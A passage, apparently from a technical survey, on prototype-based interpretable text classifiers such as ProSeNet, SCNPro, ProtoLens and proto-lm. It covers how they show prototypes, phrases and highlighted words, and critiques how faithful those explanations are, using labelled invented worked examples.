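The model learns the colours by predicting each word's neighbours from that word's four numbers. Topic and sentiment labels help keep hue and saturation to their assigned meanings.

Each class has two archetypes of 15 rows each, enough for eight sentences and the rows between them. The model compares a document with an archetype using dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition for lining up sequences of different lengths. It can pair the third sentence of the document with the fifth sentence row of the archetype, but it must keep both sequences in order. The distance is the average mismatch between paired rows, and the model assigns the document to the class of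 the nearest archetype.

The user sees the document's picture, the nearest archetype and two maps of where they differ, one for topic and one for sentiment. If a review matches the archetype's topic throughout but differs in sentiment in two rows, the user knows which two sentences to reread. The picture is useful only to someone who knows which hue stands for which topic. Unlike most prototype classifiers for text, ProtoSemImage also has a decoder that turns any pixel of an archetype into a list of likely words. The paper gives no examples of these words.

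The archetypes are much less accurate than ordinary classifiers. The first column below is a set of Amazon reviews with ten classes, made from five product categories and two sentiments:

| Model | Amazon reviews | 20 Newsgroups (20 topics) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoSemImage | 41.5% | 17.8% | 69.8% |
| Same model with vectors as prototypes | 39.1% | 17.0% | 68.9% |
| Same pixels with an ordinary output layer | 62.1% | 44.5% | 85.1% |
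| TextCNN, an ordinary classifier | 61.8% | 54.8% | 84.0% |

On the Amazon reviews, an ordinary output layer on top of the coloured pixels did as well as TextCNN, so the colours retain enough information for that task. The loss of 20.6 points comes from comparing documents with archetypes, the step that gives the user something to look at. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki trained on only 10,000 documents per dataset for six epochs, so longer training might narrow the gap. Pictures still beat vectors in all three repeated runs on the Amazon reviews, by 4.3 to 11.8 points.

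The ProtoSemImage researchers also ran a shuffling test, which the ProtoryNet paper did not include. They joined passages on two different topics and asked for the topic of the first, so only the order could reveal the answer. ProtoSemImage was 83.7% accurate, but only 40.7% accurate after the researchers shuffled the sentences. The version with vectors scored 74.4%. The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 20%, but a model that ignored order could still recognise both topics and guess between them, which would give about 50%. The drop after shuffling still shows that ProtoSemImage uses order. An ordinary network that reads sentences in sequence scored higher, at 91.6%.

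Shuffling changed accuracy on the Amazon reviews by only 0.3 points, so a user who explained a prediction on similar reviews by the order of the rows would probably be wrong. The paper reports no test of whether people can read the pictures.

### Sentences that depend on each other

ProtoryNet encodes each sentence separately, so its encoding of "Unbelievable!" in the garage review can't reflect what the word refers to. After a good meal, the same word would be praise. The slow-service prototype has the same problem if a customer writes "Friends warned us that everyone waits an hour for coffee here. They were wrong." The first sentence would closely match the prototype, but the second, which reverses its meaning, doesn't mention coffee or waiting. A recurrent network could learn that some prototypes reverse the one before, but only if "They were wrong" matches a prototype that separates it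 from other short complaints. ProtoSurE can't learn this because it ignores sentence order when it adds up the sentences. Wei and colleagues list ignoring the order and assuming that each sentence makes sense by itself as limitations.

### Two opinions in one sentence

Splitting a review into sentences separates opinions only if the customer put them in different sentences. ProtoSurE's example adds 0.45 to the Positive total for a sentence that is half complaint. ProtoryNet has the opposite problem with a favourable Yelp review that calls a restaurant "pricey but well worth it". The active prototype for that sentence is a complaint about spending money and getting poor service, with a sentiment score of 0.028. The model still classified the review as positive, but the line on the screen drops almost to zero at a sentence that recommends the restaurant.

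When only one prototype is active per sentence, a small difference in similarity scores can decide which part of a mixed sentence the explanation reflects. Suppose ProtoryNet compares "The waiter was lovely but our drinks took forty minutes" with a prototype about slow service and one about friendly staff, and the invented scores are 0.93 and 0.92. The model sets the 0.92 to zero, so the user sees only a complaint about waiting. If the customer had written "wonderful" instead of "lovely", the order might have been reversed, and the user would have seen only praise for the staff.

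## Cutting the text down to phrases

Cutting a sentence into phrases can separate the opinions in it. In "The waiter was lovely but our drinks took forty minutes", one prototype could match "the waiter was lovely" and another "our drinks took forty minutes".

Designers can shorten a display by cutting down the text that represents the prototype, or by showing only the part of the customer's review that matched it. The two kinds of display look alike on the screen. Suppose a user sees "waited forty minutes" beside a Negative prediction. If the phrase comes from the prototype, it describes what the model compares every review with, but if it comes from the review, it shows where the match was and not what the model compared it with. A display should therefore label each phrase with its source.

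### Deleting words from a prototype

After ordinary projection, a ProSeNet prototype is the embedding of a whole training review, including words that have little to do with the prototype's meaning. Ming and colleagues therefore also project prototypes onto subsequences. A subsequence keeps some of a text's words in their original order, but the words need not be adjacent. For example, "waited forty minutes nobody apologised" is a subsequence of the review about drinks.

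Checking every subsequence is impossible in practice. Each word can stay or go, so a 25-word review has 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, subsequences. The same paper applies ProSeNet to proteins, which are chains of up to 512 units, and for those the number has 155 digits. ProSeNet uses beam search instead, which follows only a few promising candidates:

1. Find the three training texts closest to the prototype vector.
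2. Make every version of them that has one word fewer.
3. Encode these versions, score them and keep the best three.
4. Repeat the last two steps on the three that remain.
5. Take the best-scoring subsequence and make its embedding the new prototype vector.

With three 25-word reviews, the first round produces 75 candidates. Even if the search continued down to single words, it would encode fewer than 1,000 strings in total.

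The search can miss good phrases because it deletes one word at a time. For example, if a review includes "the service was not quick", deleting only "not" turns a complaint into praise, and deleting only "quick" leaves nonsense. The search may discard both versions because they score badly, so it might never reach the version without either word, which could have been fine.

It isn't clear how the search scores subsequences. The printed formula selects a subsequence only by how close its embedding is to the prototype, but the next sentence defines a symbol for subsequence length that doesn't appear in the formula. Ming and colleagues also write that they prefer shorter prototypes, so a length penalty was probably left out of the printed formula by mistake.

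The penalty would change the outcome. Suppose that one of the reviews near the invented slow-service prototype is "The service was not quick and we waited an hour". The distances below are invented, and so is the penalty of 0.05 per word:

| Candidate | Words | Distance from the prototype | Distance plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service was not quick and we waited an hour | 10 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
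| The service was quick and we waited an hour | 9 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| service quick waited hour | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| waited hour | 2 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Without a penalty, the search picks "service quick waited hour", which is closer to the prototype than the full review is. But it has lost the "not", so a reader could take "service quick" as a compliment. With the penalty, the search picks "waited hour", which is clearer but still not natural English. Neither problem affects the encoder, because it learned to separate good reviews from bad ones, and "waited" and "hour" may be enough for that.

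### How much shorter the prototypes became

Shortening reduced the average prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words on Yelp and from 274.5 to 130.7 units on proteins. Ming and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy on either task, but they don't give the accuracies. The Yelp prototypes shrank by a smaller share because the reviews had fewer than 25 words to begin with.

The printed examples give a better idea of the result. ProSeNet's display keeps the whole review and puts the surviving words in capitals:

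| Surviving words | Class | Some of the deleted words |
|---|---|---|
| excellent food nice was amazing | Positive | decor, the salmon, a little pricey for the proportions |
| is awesome! I love great super friendly delicious | Positive | selection, staff, food |
| pizza is good but won't slow not | Negative | order again, extremely, delivery |

The search mostly kept words of praise and blame and dropped the things that customers were praising or blaming, which fits an encoder that had to learn only sentiment. The last row keeps "won't" without its verb and "slow" without the delivery it described. Ming and colleagues had rejected a decoder partly because it might not produce meaningful sequences, and their shortened prototypes have a milder form of this weakness. Shortening also removes ordinary projection's guarantee that a customer wrote the displayed text.

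In the first row, the search deleted the review's only complaint, which was about price. This misleads the user if the prototype vector is still the embedding of the whole review, because the complaint then affects every similarity score but isn't shown. If the vector is the embedding of the remaining words, the complaint doesn't affect the comparison and can be left out of the display.

In the notes to *tf prosenet*, an unofficial reimplementation of ProSeNet, the developer calls the paper ambiguous on this point and guesses that shortening only helps with interpretation. The paper's formula suggests that shortening also changes the model, because it replaces the prototype vector with the embedding of the subsequence. The accuracy comparison suggests the same, since there would be no reason to compare accuracy if shortening changed only the display.

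If the formula is right, the capitalized words are the prototype and the lower-case words are only background, although most users will read both. The crowd workers who judged ProSeNet's matches saw prototypes in this format, so their answers don't show whether anyone could understand "pizza is good but won't slow not" by itself.

### Shortening with a limit on the change

Friedrich and colleagues let users prune a sentence prototype as long as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old and new versions stays above a threshold, which is 0.8 by default and which users can change. Pruning cut one restaurant prototype from 36 words to 13, removing the sentence about Jayden, the helpful employee, and cut another from 27 words to 16. Both prototypes lost their endings but kept their beginnings intact, so they are much easier to read than ProSeNet's strings.

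The threshold limits how far the vector moves, but pruning can still change the meaning. A sentence and its opposite can share nearly all their words, and an encoder may place them close together. This is a good reason to have a person check the pruned text, since they would notice a missing "not" at once.

Pruning shortened the prototypes' text, but it also changed which prototypes were used to explain the same prediction. For the review that praises good food and kind service, the "great hidden gem" prototype had been the most important, but after pruning it was no longer among the top four. A prototype whose text hadn't changed took its place because its class weight had risen from 3.04 to 5.02, probably because Friedrich and colleagues retrain the output layer after users change the prototypes.

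### Groups of words in Proto-Trex

Some models start with a prototype for a whole text and remove what they can from it. Others compare small pieces of text from the beginning, so their prototypes never have to represent anything longer.

The word-level version of Proto-Trex gives every word in the review its own contextual vector. A prototype stands for a short group of words, for example four. The model compares it with groups of four from the review, but a 30-word review has 27,405 of these even if the words must stay in order. Friedrich and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the number:

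- **Sliding windows.** The model considers only adjacent words, which leaves 27 groups. It can also skip words at regular intervals, so that a group covers the first, third, fifth and seventh words.
- **Attention.** An extra layer scores the words and keeps the most important ones, normally twice as many as the prototype's length. For a group of four it keeps eight words, which form 70 groups.

Attention should suit language better, because related words are often far apart. From "We waited, believe it or not, an hour", it could pick "we waited an hour", which no window of four adjacent words contains. In practice it was less accurate with all three language models on the Yelp reviews:

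| Language model | Sliding windows | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.10% | 89.66% |
| GPT-2 | 95.32% | 94.16% |
| DistilBERT | 92.71% | 91.09% |

Projection didn't suit these prototypes, probably because a prototype can represent what many occurrences of a word have in common. Projection would replace that with a single occurrence, including the peculiarities of its sentence.

Proto-Trex therefore does not change the word-level prototypes after training and displays the nearest words from the training data. A user sees four words that approximate the vector, but not the sentence that determined their meaning.

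When the researchers removed the vector of the most important prototype for each film review, the accuracy of the GPT-2 version fell from 84.57% to 49.91%, which is no better than guessing. This shows that the model depends on the vector, but not whether the four displayed words describe it well.

### Phrases of fixed length in SCNPro

A convolutional network slides a small filter along the text and computes a vector for each window of adjacent words. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Convolutional Sequence Model by Learning Local Prototypes with Adaptation Regularization*, built a prototype classifier called SCNPro on such a network. For reviews, it uses windows of three, four and five tokens (punctuation marks count as tokens), and each window length has its own prototypes. The model works like this:

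1. It computes a vector for every window in the review.
2. It scores each window against each prototype of the same length, using exp(−d²) as ProSeNet does.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest score in the review.
4. It multiplies these scores by class weights and adds them up.

Training ends with a projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest window from a training text of the same class. For a negative Yelp review, Ni and colleagues print this explanation:

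| Phrase in the review | Prototype | Similarity score | Class weight for Negative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is terrible . | absolutely terrible . | 0.99 | 1.53 | 1.51 |
| very disappointed . | is the worst | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| was nice but the | good. but the | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Neither operation needs a separate step here. The phrase on the left is the part of the review that matched, and the phrase on the right is what it matched. Both phrases have the same length. Each prototype represents the meaning of a few adjacent words, so the model doesn't need to search for words to delete.

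Ni and colleagues present this as an answer to ProSeNet's beam search. They argue that ProSeNet still compares whole texts, so its search tends to remove only marginal words and designers can't set the length of the result. They add that the search is too slow for long sequences such as heartbeat recordings. Ming and colleagues didn't use shortening on their heartbeat data, which fits this objection, though they give no reason. The Yelp prototypes kept three quarters of their length, which fits the point about marginal words. This is expected, because the shortened text has to stay close to a vector that represented a whole review.

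The short phrases cost some accuracy. These are averages over ten runs on reviews of 30 to 50 words:

| Model | Yelp, two classes | Yelp, five classes | Amazon, two classes | Amazon, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNPro | 95.17% | 70.04% | 92.05% | 67.34% |
| Same kind of network, no prototypes | 95.69% | 70.37% | 92.75% | 68.11% |
| ProSeNet | 96.36% | 68.94% | 94.01% | 67.41% |

The prototypes themselves account for less than one percentage point. ProSeNet's larger lead on the two-class tasks probably comes from its recurrent encoder, since plain recurrent networks also beat plain convolutional ones on those tasks.

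### Fragments that are hard to read

A window of three to five tokens often starts or ends in the middle of a phrase. Two of the strongest prototypes on Yelp are "food poisoning from their", which counts towards Negative, and "were able to", which counts towards Positive. Customers probably write "were able to" about staff who fitted them in without a booking or changed a dish, but a user can't learn that from three words. A window can also run across the end of a sentence, as in "not good . food". Ni and colleagues acknowledge that the learned prototypes "may not necessarily be phrases".

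One of SCNPro's negative prototypes is "took over an hour", a real counterpart to the invented slow-service prototype. SCNPro gives each word one fixed vector, as older word embeddings do. If the network has a single convolutional layer, the vector for "took over an hour" depends only on those four words, so the display shows all the text that went into it.

The same property keeps the model from using anything outside the window. A customer might write "At the place next door it took over an hour, but here we ate at once." The words in the window are identical to the prototype's, so the similarity score is 1 and the prototype adds its full weight of 1.43 to the Negative total. In two of the printed Amazon examples, the review repeats a prototype word for word ("easy to put on" and "do n't buy"), and both score 1.00.

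Longer windows or more layers would help. A second layer combines neighbouring windows, so each vector covers more words. With *l* layers and filters of *w* words, a vector covers *l*(*w* − 1) + 1 words, which is seven for three layers of size three. The displayed phrase would then have to be longer too.

*Prototypical Convolutional Neural Network for a Phrase-Based Explanation of Sentiment Classification* (Pluciński, Lango and Stefanowski, 2021) also uses phrases as prototypes in a convolutional network. *Learning to Select Prototypical Parts for Interpretable Sequential Data Modeling* (Zhang, Gao and Ma, 2023) introduces SESM, a model that has no fixed window and instead learns to select subsequences of the input, each meant to capture a different concept. To find out what a concept means, a user compares the short extracts that SESM selects for it in several texts, so no single text has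 to represent the concept.

### Picking a phrase from the input with ProtoLens

ProtoLens also chooses phrases of varying length, but only from the input. Its prototypes are vectors near the average of a few training sentences, and Wei and Zhu show users those whole sentences. To explain a prediction, the model has to find the part of the review that fits each prototype best:

1. It divides the review into n-grams, which are runs of *n* adjacent words.
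2. It encodes each n-gram and measures its cosine similarity with the prototype, which gives a list of scores from the start of the review to the end.
3. A small neural network reads this list and describes the promising regions with several bell curves. Each curve has a centre μ, a width σ and a weight.
4. The model takes the curve with the largest weight and extracts the span from μ − σ to μ + σ.
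5. It encodes the extracted words by themselves and measures their similarity with the prototype. A logistic regression uses these similarities to make the prediction.

The set of bell curves is called a Gaussian mixture. The network assigns the weights by stick-breaking, which gives each curve in turn a fraction of the remaining weight. If the first curve gets 0.6 and the second gets half of the remainder, the second curve's weight is 0.2. Later curves can end up with almost no weight, so the model can use as few curves as necessary.

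The model repeats the process for every prototype. With 50 prototypes and overlapping five-word n-grams, a 200-word review needs 196 encodings for the n-grams and another 50 for the extracted spans.

An earlier version of the method, in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, hides the rest of the review instead of cutting out the span. It multiplies the input by a mask and encodes the result. The span function sets the mask's value at each position *x*:

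m(x) = min(max((R + σ − |μ − x|) / R, 0), 1)

Positions within σ of the centre get a value of 1. Beyond that, the value falls steadily and reaches 0 after another *R* positions. The designers choose *R*, and a larger *R* gives the span softer edges.

Suppose a customer writes "The soup was wonderful but we waited an hour for two coffees and left." With n-grams of three words, the review has 12 positions. The table shows the middle of the list, with invented similarities to the slow-service prototype and an invented curve with μ = 7, σ = 1 and *R* = 2:

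| Position | N-gram | Similarity | Value of the span function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | wonderful but we | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 | but we waited | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 6 | we waited an | 0.70 | 1 |
| 7 | waited an hour | 0.82 | 1 |
| 8 | an hour for | 0.66 | 1 |
| 9 | hour for two | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 10 | for two coffees | 0.30 | 0 |

The published version would extract positions 6 to 8, which cover the words "we waited an hour for". The words about the wonderful soup do not affect this prototype's final score.

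Soft edges are useful in training because a small change in μ or σ changes the mask slightly, and the model can learn from the effect. But they are awkward to display, because a word with a value of 0.5 is half hidden from the encoder and must be either shown to the user or left out. The preprint also defines the mask as containing only zeros and ones, which doesn't fit a function that gives fractions. The published version avoids both problems with a hard cut.

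Neither version fully explains how training moves the centre to the best match. The training loss rewards bell curves that fit the similarity scores, which lie between −1 and 1, but their centres are positions, which run from 0 to the number of n-grams. As written, the loss would pull every centre towards the start of the review. The code may handle this differently, and the printed examples do include relevant phrases from the middle and end of reviews.

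### The effect of n

Wei and Zhu tried n-grams of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 words, and five gave the best accuracy on all the datasets they plotted. They suggest that shorter n-grams contain too little context and longer ones add noise. For example, "hour" alone could belong to a complaint or to a restaurant's opening times, while a nine-word phrase could easily include an unrelated comment about the soup. They compared the lengths only on accuracy, so five words may not give users the clearest phrases.

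An extracted span made of whole five-word n-grams should have at least five words, but the paper's examples include "highly entertaining flick", which has three, and "good movie to see", which has four. Either the model behind these examples used shorter n-grams or the researchers trimmed the phrases by hand.

The paper also claims that ProtoLens beats earlier prototype models on every dataset. Its figures for ProtoryNet are identical to those Hong and colleagues reported for a version with a frozen encoder. That comparison may be fair if ProtoLens doesn't train its encoder either, but the paper doesn't make this clear. Compared with the fully trained ProtoryNet, ProtoLens scores 1.1 points lower on IMDB, the same on Yelp, and 0.2 to 1.9 points higher on the Amazon, hotel and Steam reviews. With a newer encoder, bge-m3, ProtoLens reached 0.924 on IMDB, so the choice of encoder matters about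 as much as the choice between phrases and sentences.

### What a phrase hides

A phrase on the screen looks self-contained, but words outside it can influence the explanation in two ways. They can change the phrase's vector, and they can change which phrase the model picks:

| Model | Do outside words change the vector? | Do outside words change the choice of phrase? |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-Trex, sliding windows | Yes, because the transformer mixes them in | Yes, because they change the vectors that compete |
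| SCNPro, one layer | No | Only if another phrase scores higher |
| ProtoLens, published version | No, because it encodes the span alone | Yes, because the network reads all the scores |

Proto-Trex takes a phrase's context into account but can't display it. A user could see "took over an hour" matched with a complaint about waiting and find it convincing. But the vector for those four words might also contain traces of "but here we ate at once", and nothing on the screen would show how much they affected the match. SCNPro avoids this problem because it displays everything it compares, but it ignores the context.

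ProtoLens encodes the extracted span again without its surroundings, so the vector depends only on the words shown to the user. Its choice of span is harder to follow. The network computes the span's centre as a fraction of the review's length, which is 0.58 of 12 positions in the soup example. If the customer added a long paragraph about parking, the same fraction would point into that paragraph. The network can learn to correct for this because it also takes the new scores as input, but a user who sees "we waited an hour for" can't tell whether the parking paragraph affected the choice. A designer could check by deleting the text outside the span and running the model again. If the model then picks another phrase, the first one was a less complete explanation than it seemed.

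ProtoLens also extracts only one span for each prototype. If a customer complains about waiting for coffee in one sentence and for the bill in another, the display will show only one of the complaints.

The model extracts a span even if nothing in the review fits. One of the preprint's examples is a favourable review of a film about Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese leader. For one prototype, the model extracted "is a story of injustice, struggle", cutting off a list before "brutality". The sentences beside it praise films as visually stunning and absorbing, while the phrase describes the film's subject and shares little with them except the word "story". The model gave the match a low similarity score of 0.319, but a user who skipped the numbers would see a strange comparison.

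### A phrase beside whole sentences

For another prototype, ProtoLens extracted the phrase "good movie to see" from the Lumumba review, with a similarity score of 0.732. The display puts this phrase next to three whole sentences listed for the prototype. The first, "In all it is a good movie to see," appears word for word in the review, so the review probably came from the training data.

A user would expect an almost perfect score, because the phrase comes from a sentence on the list. The score is lower for at least two possible reasons. Alignment moves the prototype towards the average of three embeddings, so it differs from the embedding of that sentence. The model also compares a four-word fragment with a vector built from whole sentences, and encoders often place a fragment some distance from the sentence it came from, even when a person would say they mean the same. A score of 0.732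 could therefore be close to the best that any phrase can achieve, or a mediocre match, and the display doesn't show which.

Designers could put phrases on both sides. ProtoLens can extract a span from any text, so it could also run on the sentences listed for each prototype and show what it picks from them. For the slow-service prototype, the result might look like this, with all the extracted phrases invented:

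| Text | Phrase that the prototype picks |
|---|---|
| The customer's review: The soup was wonderful but we waited an hour for two coffees and left. | we waited an hour for |
| Training sentence: We waited forty minutes for our drinks and nobody apologised. | and nobody apologised |
| Training sentence: Our starters took an hour. | starters took an hour |

The middle row would be useful to a user. The training sentence looks like an obvious match for the customer's long wait, but the prototype would be responding to the missing apology, which the customer never mentioned.

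## Highlighting and masking words

A phrase on its own loses its context. Designers can instead print the whole text and mark the words that matter. For the invented slow-service prototype, the display might be:

We **waited** forty **minutes** for our drinks and nobody apologised.

The bold type could show either a keyword mask or a highlight. A keyword mask keeps or drops each word before the model compares anything, so the model would have compared only "waited minutes" with the customer's review, and the missing apology would not have affected the similarity score. A highlight marks words by an importance score. If the bold type is a highlight, the model probably compared the whole sentence, and a separate calculation afterwards rated those two words as the most important.

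Users can't tell a highlight from a fixed mask by looking, but designers can test which it is by changing an unmarked word. If only "apologised" is marked and "nobody apologised" becomes "everybody apologised", the similarity score stays the same under a fixed mask but may change a lot under a highlight.

ProtoLens uses a kind of mask, encoding only a span cut from the review. Proto-Trex's attention filter also discards words, but the vectors it keeps already contain some information from the discarded ones.

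### A mask for each prototype

The Bayesian Case Model, or BCM (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015), sorts examples into clusters. Each cluster has a prototype, which is a real example from the data, and a mask of ones and zeros that marks which features matter for that cluster. The features are things people can name, such as the ingredients of a recipe, so BCM needs no encoder and people can read its masks directly. In a set of recipes, it found a chili cluster whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose important ingredients were beer, chili powder and tomato.

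The mask takes part in the calculation. For each feature, the model gives every possible value *v* a starting weight:

g(v) = λ(1 + c) if the mask is 1 and *v* is the prototype's value

g(v) = λ otherwise

The higher the weight, the more likely an example in that cluster is to have that value. For handwritten digits, Kim and colleagues set λ to 1 and *c* to 50. Suppose the same settings apply to a feature with two values, "contains beer" and "doesn't contain beer". If the mask is 1, the weights are 51 and 1, so a recipe in the chili cluster has about a 98% probability of containing beer. If the mask is 0, both weights are 1 and the probability is 50%. The model then adjusts these starting values to the data. Changing a single entry in the mask can therefore move recipes from one cluster to another.

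BCM's mask can also mark missing features. For the digits, it marked areas with no ink, since a 7 differs from a 9 partly in having no loop on the left. Highlighting a sentence can't do this, because it only colours words that are there. This would be a drawback for a prototype like ProtoTEx's negative one, which stands for the absence of propaganda.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues asked 24 people to match recipes to clusters. The participants saw only a recipe's ingredients and chose from four to six clusters. Half of the questions described each cluster by its BCM prototype. The other half used an equally long list of the cluster's most typical ingredients according to LDA, a standard topic model. Participants were right 85.9% of the time with the prototypes and 71.3% with the lists, a statistically significant difference. They took about as long with both and didn't prefer either.

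This result is good evidence for showing real examples, whose ingredients belong together, while those in a list of typical ingredients may not. But it isn't evidence for masks, because the researchers didn't mark the important ingredients in the prototypes they showed.

### Deleting words to see which ones matter

BCM can switch a feature off because each feature is separate. An encoder mixes the words of a text into one vector, so there is no entry for "waited" to switch off. Fanconi and colleagues therefore leave their classifier as it is and work out the important words afterwards, as follows:

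1. Delete each word of the text in turn, encode what remains and measure its similarity.
2. Remove the word whose loss lowers the similarity most.
3. Repeat until ten words are gone.
4. Treat the total fall in similarity as the whole effect.
5. Highlight the smallest set of removed words that accounts for at least 75% of it.

Words in a customer's review are compared for similarity with the prototypes that most affect the prediction, and words in a prototype's displayed text are compared with the review.

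Take the invented review "We waited an hour for two coffees". Its embedding, (0.5, −0.2, 0.6), has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the slow-service prototype, (0.9, −0.4, 0.2). Suppose that the designers stop after four deletions instead of ten, and get these invented results:

| Word deleted | Remaining text | Similarity | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | We waited an hour for two coffees | 0.80 | 0% |
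| waited | We an hour for two coffees | 0.55 | 63% |
| hour | We an for two coffees | 0.45 | 88% |
| two | We an for coffees | 0.42 | 95% |
| coffees | We an for | 0.40 | 100% |

The total fall is 0.40, and 75% of that is 0.30. Deleting "waited" accounts for 0.25, which isn't enough. Deleting "hour" as well brings the fall to 0.35, so the display highlights both words.

The number of highlighted words depends on the text, and the words need not be adjacent. The percentage is easy to misread because it is a share of the fall in similarity, not of the original similarity. In the example, the highlighted words explain 88% of the fall but only 44% of the original similarity, since the remaining words, "We an for", still score 0.40. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume ten deletions can erase the similarity between any two sentences. An assumption like this is hard to avoid, because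 even unrelated texts can have a cosine similarity well above zero. It is more of a problem for long texts, because deleting ten words from a 200-word review might hardly lower the similarity. The display would then highlight the words responsible for 75% of a very small fall.

The method is also slow. A 20-word sentence needs 155 encodings over ten rounds, from 20 in the first to 11 in the tenth, and the displayed text of each prototype needs its own series of encodings.

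### The same prototype with different words highlighted

Because the highlights on a prototype depend on the review, the same displayed text can look different in two explanations. An invented example:

| Customer's review | Words highlighted in "We waited forty minutes for our drinks and nobody apologised" |
|---|---|
| We waited an hour for two coffees | waited, minutes |
| They mixed up our order and never said sorry | nobody, apologised |

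This could help with prototypes like the review of a plodding, poorly written film, which Fanconi and colleagues' model matched with two different complaints. Highlights can show whether "plodding" or "poorly written" mattered more in each case. But because the highlights can differ from case to case, a designer who lists a model's prototypes for users has no single set of words to highlight.

### Two tests for highlighted words

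Researchers usually test highlights with two measures, both based on the probability that the model gives to its predicted class:

comprehensiveness = probability for the full text − probability without the highlighted words

sufficiency = probability for the full text − probability for the highlighted words alone

Good highlights have high comprehensiveness, because removing those words greatly lowers the predicted probability, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words barely lowers it. In an invented example, a classifier gives "We waited an hour for two coffees" a 0.90 probability of being Negative, and the highlighted words are "waited" and "hour". Removing them lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. Keeping only them gives 0.86, so sufficiency is 0.04.

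Fanconi and colleagues ran both tests on film reviews. They compared their model with an older recurrent network that first selects some words, called a rationale, and then classifies the text from those words alone. Both measures are in percentage points:

| Model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes with highlights | 52.90 | 2.63 | 82.65% |
| Rationale baseline | 19.12 | 5.81 | 73.84% |

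The prototype model did better on both measures, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Fanconi and colleagues conclude that only their method shows all the words behind a prediction. There are reasons to be more cautious:

- The baseline learns to select enough words for a prediction, not every word that supports it. If a critic calls a film both dull and clumsy, selecting "dull" may be enough, and deleting it leaves "clumsy" behind.
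- Highlighting more words tends to improve both scores, and Fanconi and colleagues don't report how many words each method marked. Their own method can mark up to ten, and the reviews they print have between 16 and 22.
- Their method picks the words whose loss most lowers the similarity to the most influential prototypes. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities, so deleting those words was almost bound to change it.

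They also tested only the highlights on the input, which were chosen for the three most influential prototypes together. The highlights on the prototypes are the new part of the display, and nobody has checked whether they are right. A designer could check them by deleting the highlighted words from a prototype's text, encoding the rest, and seeing whether its similarity to the review falls more than it does after deleting random words.

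### What the encoder makes of missing words

Both the deletion method and the two tests depend on how the encoder handles strings like "We an for two coffees", which no customer would write. The similarity could fall because "waited" and "hour" mattered, or because the encoder was never trained on anything like the remaining text, and the highlight looks the same in either case.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this matters for seven language models. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation rated most important and removed the rest, either by deletion or by infill, which replaces them with words from other texts to keep the length the same. They compared the result with 50 random sets of words of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

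Their worked example is "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", which the model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. The explanation picks "gorgeous" and "seductive":

| | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the model reads | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Score for positive | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

Deletion and infill can give very different estimates of how important the same two words are. The largest gap in the study was for a Llama 3.2 model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Highlights based on attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. But for a Qwen model on the same task, the win rate was about 77% with both methods.

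In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method, the highlighted words did worse than random words under deletion, often because the method had picked words like "a". Basu and Chakraborty also examined explanations made of reasoning steps, where a raw comprehensiveness score of 0.95 could go with a win rate of 19%, because removing almost anything damaged the output. Fanconi and colleagues don't compare their 52.90 with random deletions, so it's unclear how much of it random deletions would produce.

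*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which an explanation is faithful only if it predicts the effects of changing the input and the model's training covered that kind of change. Fanconi and colleagues' frozen encoders were probably trained on few sentences with missing words. Designers who want to use deletion could include such sentences in the encoder's training, though this would also change the model they are trying to explain.

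### Weights that no colour shows

In Fanconi and colleagues' model, each number in an embedding has a learned weight *w*, which can't be negative. The cosine similarity between two embeddings *u* and *v* is therefore:

similarity = Σ w·u·v / (√(Σ w·u²) × √(Σ w·v²))

The sums run over all the numbers in the embedding. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary cosine similarity. For the slow-service prototype and the review about coffees, changing only the third weight gives these results:

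| Weights | Similarity |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.80 |
| (1, 1, 0) | Almost 1.00 |
| (1, 1, 3) | 0.73 |

Changing the weights can make the model treat the same two texts as nearly identical or as less alike than before. The weights also affect which words the deletion method picks, since it measures the fall in this weighted similarity, but the highlighted text doesn't show them. A user who sees "waited" in bold can't tell whether the model matched it as a word about time or as a sign of an unhappy customer, though the second is more likely in a model trained on sentiment.

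Users can't interpret the individual weights, so printing them wouldn't help. Designers could instead show the similarity score with and without the weights. If a match scores 0.95 with them and 0.40 without, the user at least knows that the match depends on a learned measure of similarity that differs from a general-purpose encoder's.

Even with the weights, the prototype models in the appendix to Fanconi and colleagues' paper scored 1.3 to 6.9 points lower than the same encoders with an ordinary output layer.

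### Attention weights in proto-lm

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, get their highlights from inside the model. Proto-lm classifies a text in four steps:

1. A transformer encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, gives every token a contextual embedding.
2. A small attention layer gives each of these vectors a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights.
3. The model multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results, which gives one embedding for the whole text.
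4. The prototype layer compares this embedding with every prototype.

If "waited", "an" and "hour" have invented scores of 2, 0 and 1, their weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The display shows words with higher weights in a stronger colour.

The model uses these weights in its computation, so the colours are not a highlight calculated afterwards. Unlike the values in a mask, the weights never reach zero, so even the palest word contributes. Each weight applies to a contextual vector, so a strong colour on "waited" may partly reflect the neighbouring words.

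The model computes the weights before it compares the text with any prototype, so a review has the same colours whichever prototype is beside it. The deletion method, by contrast, can highlight different words for different prototypes.

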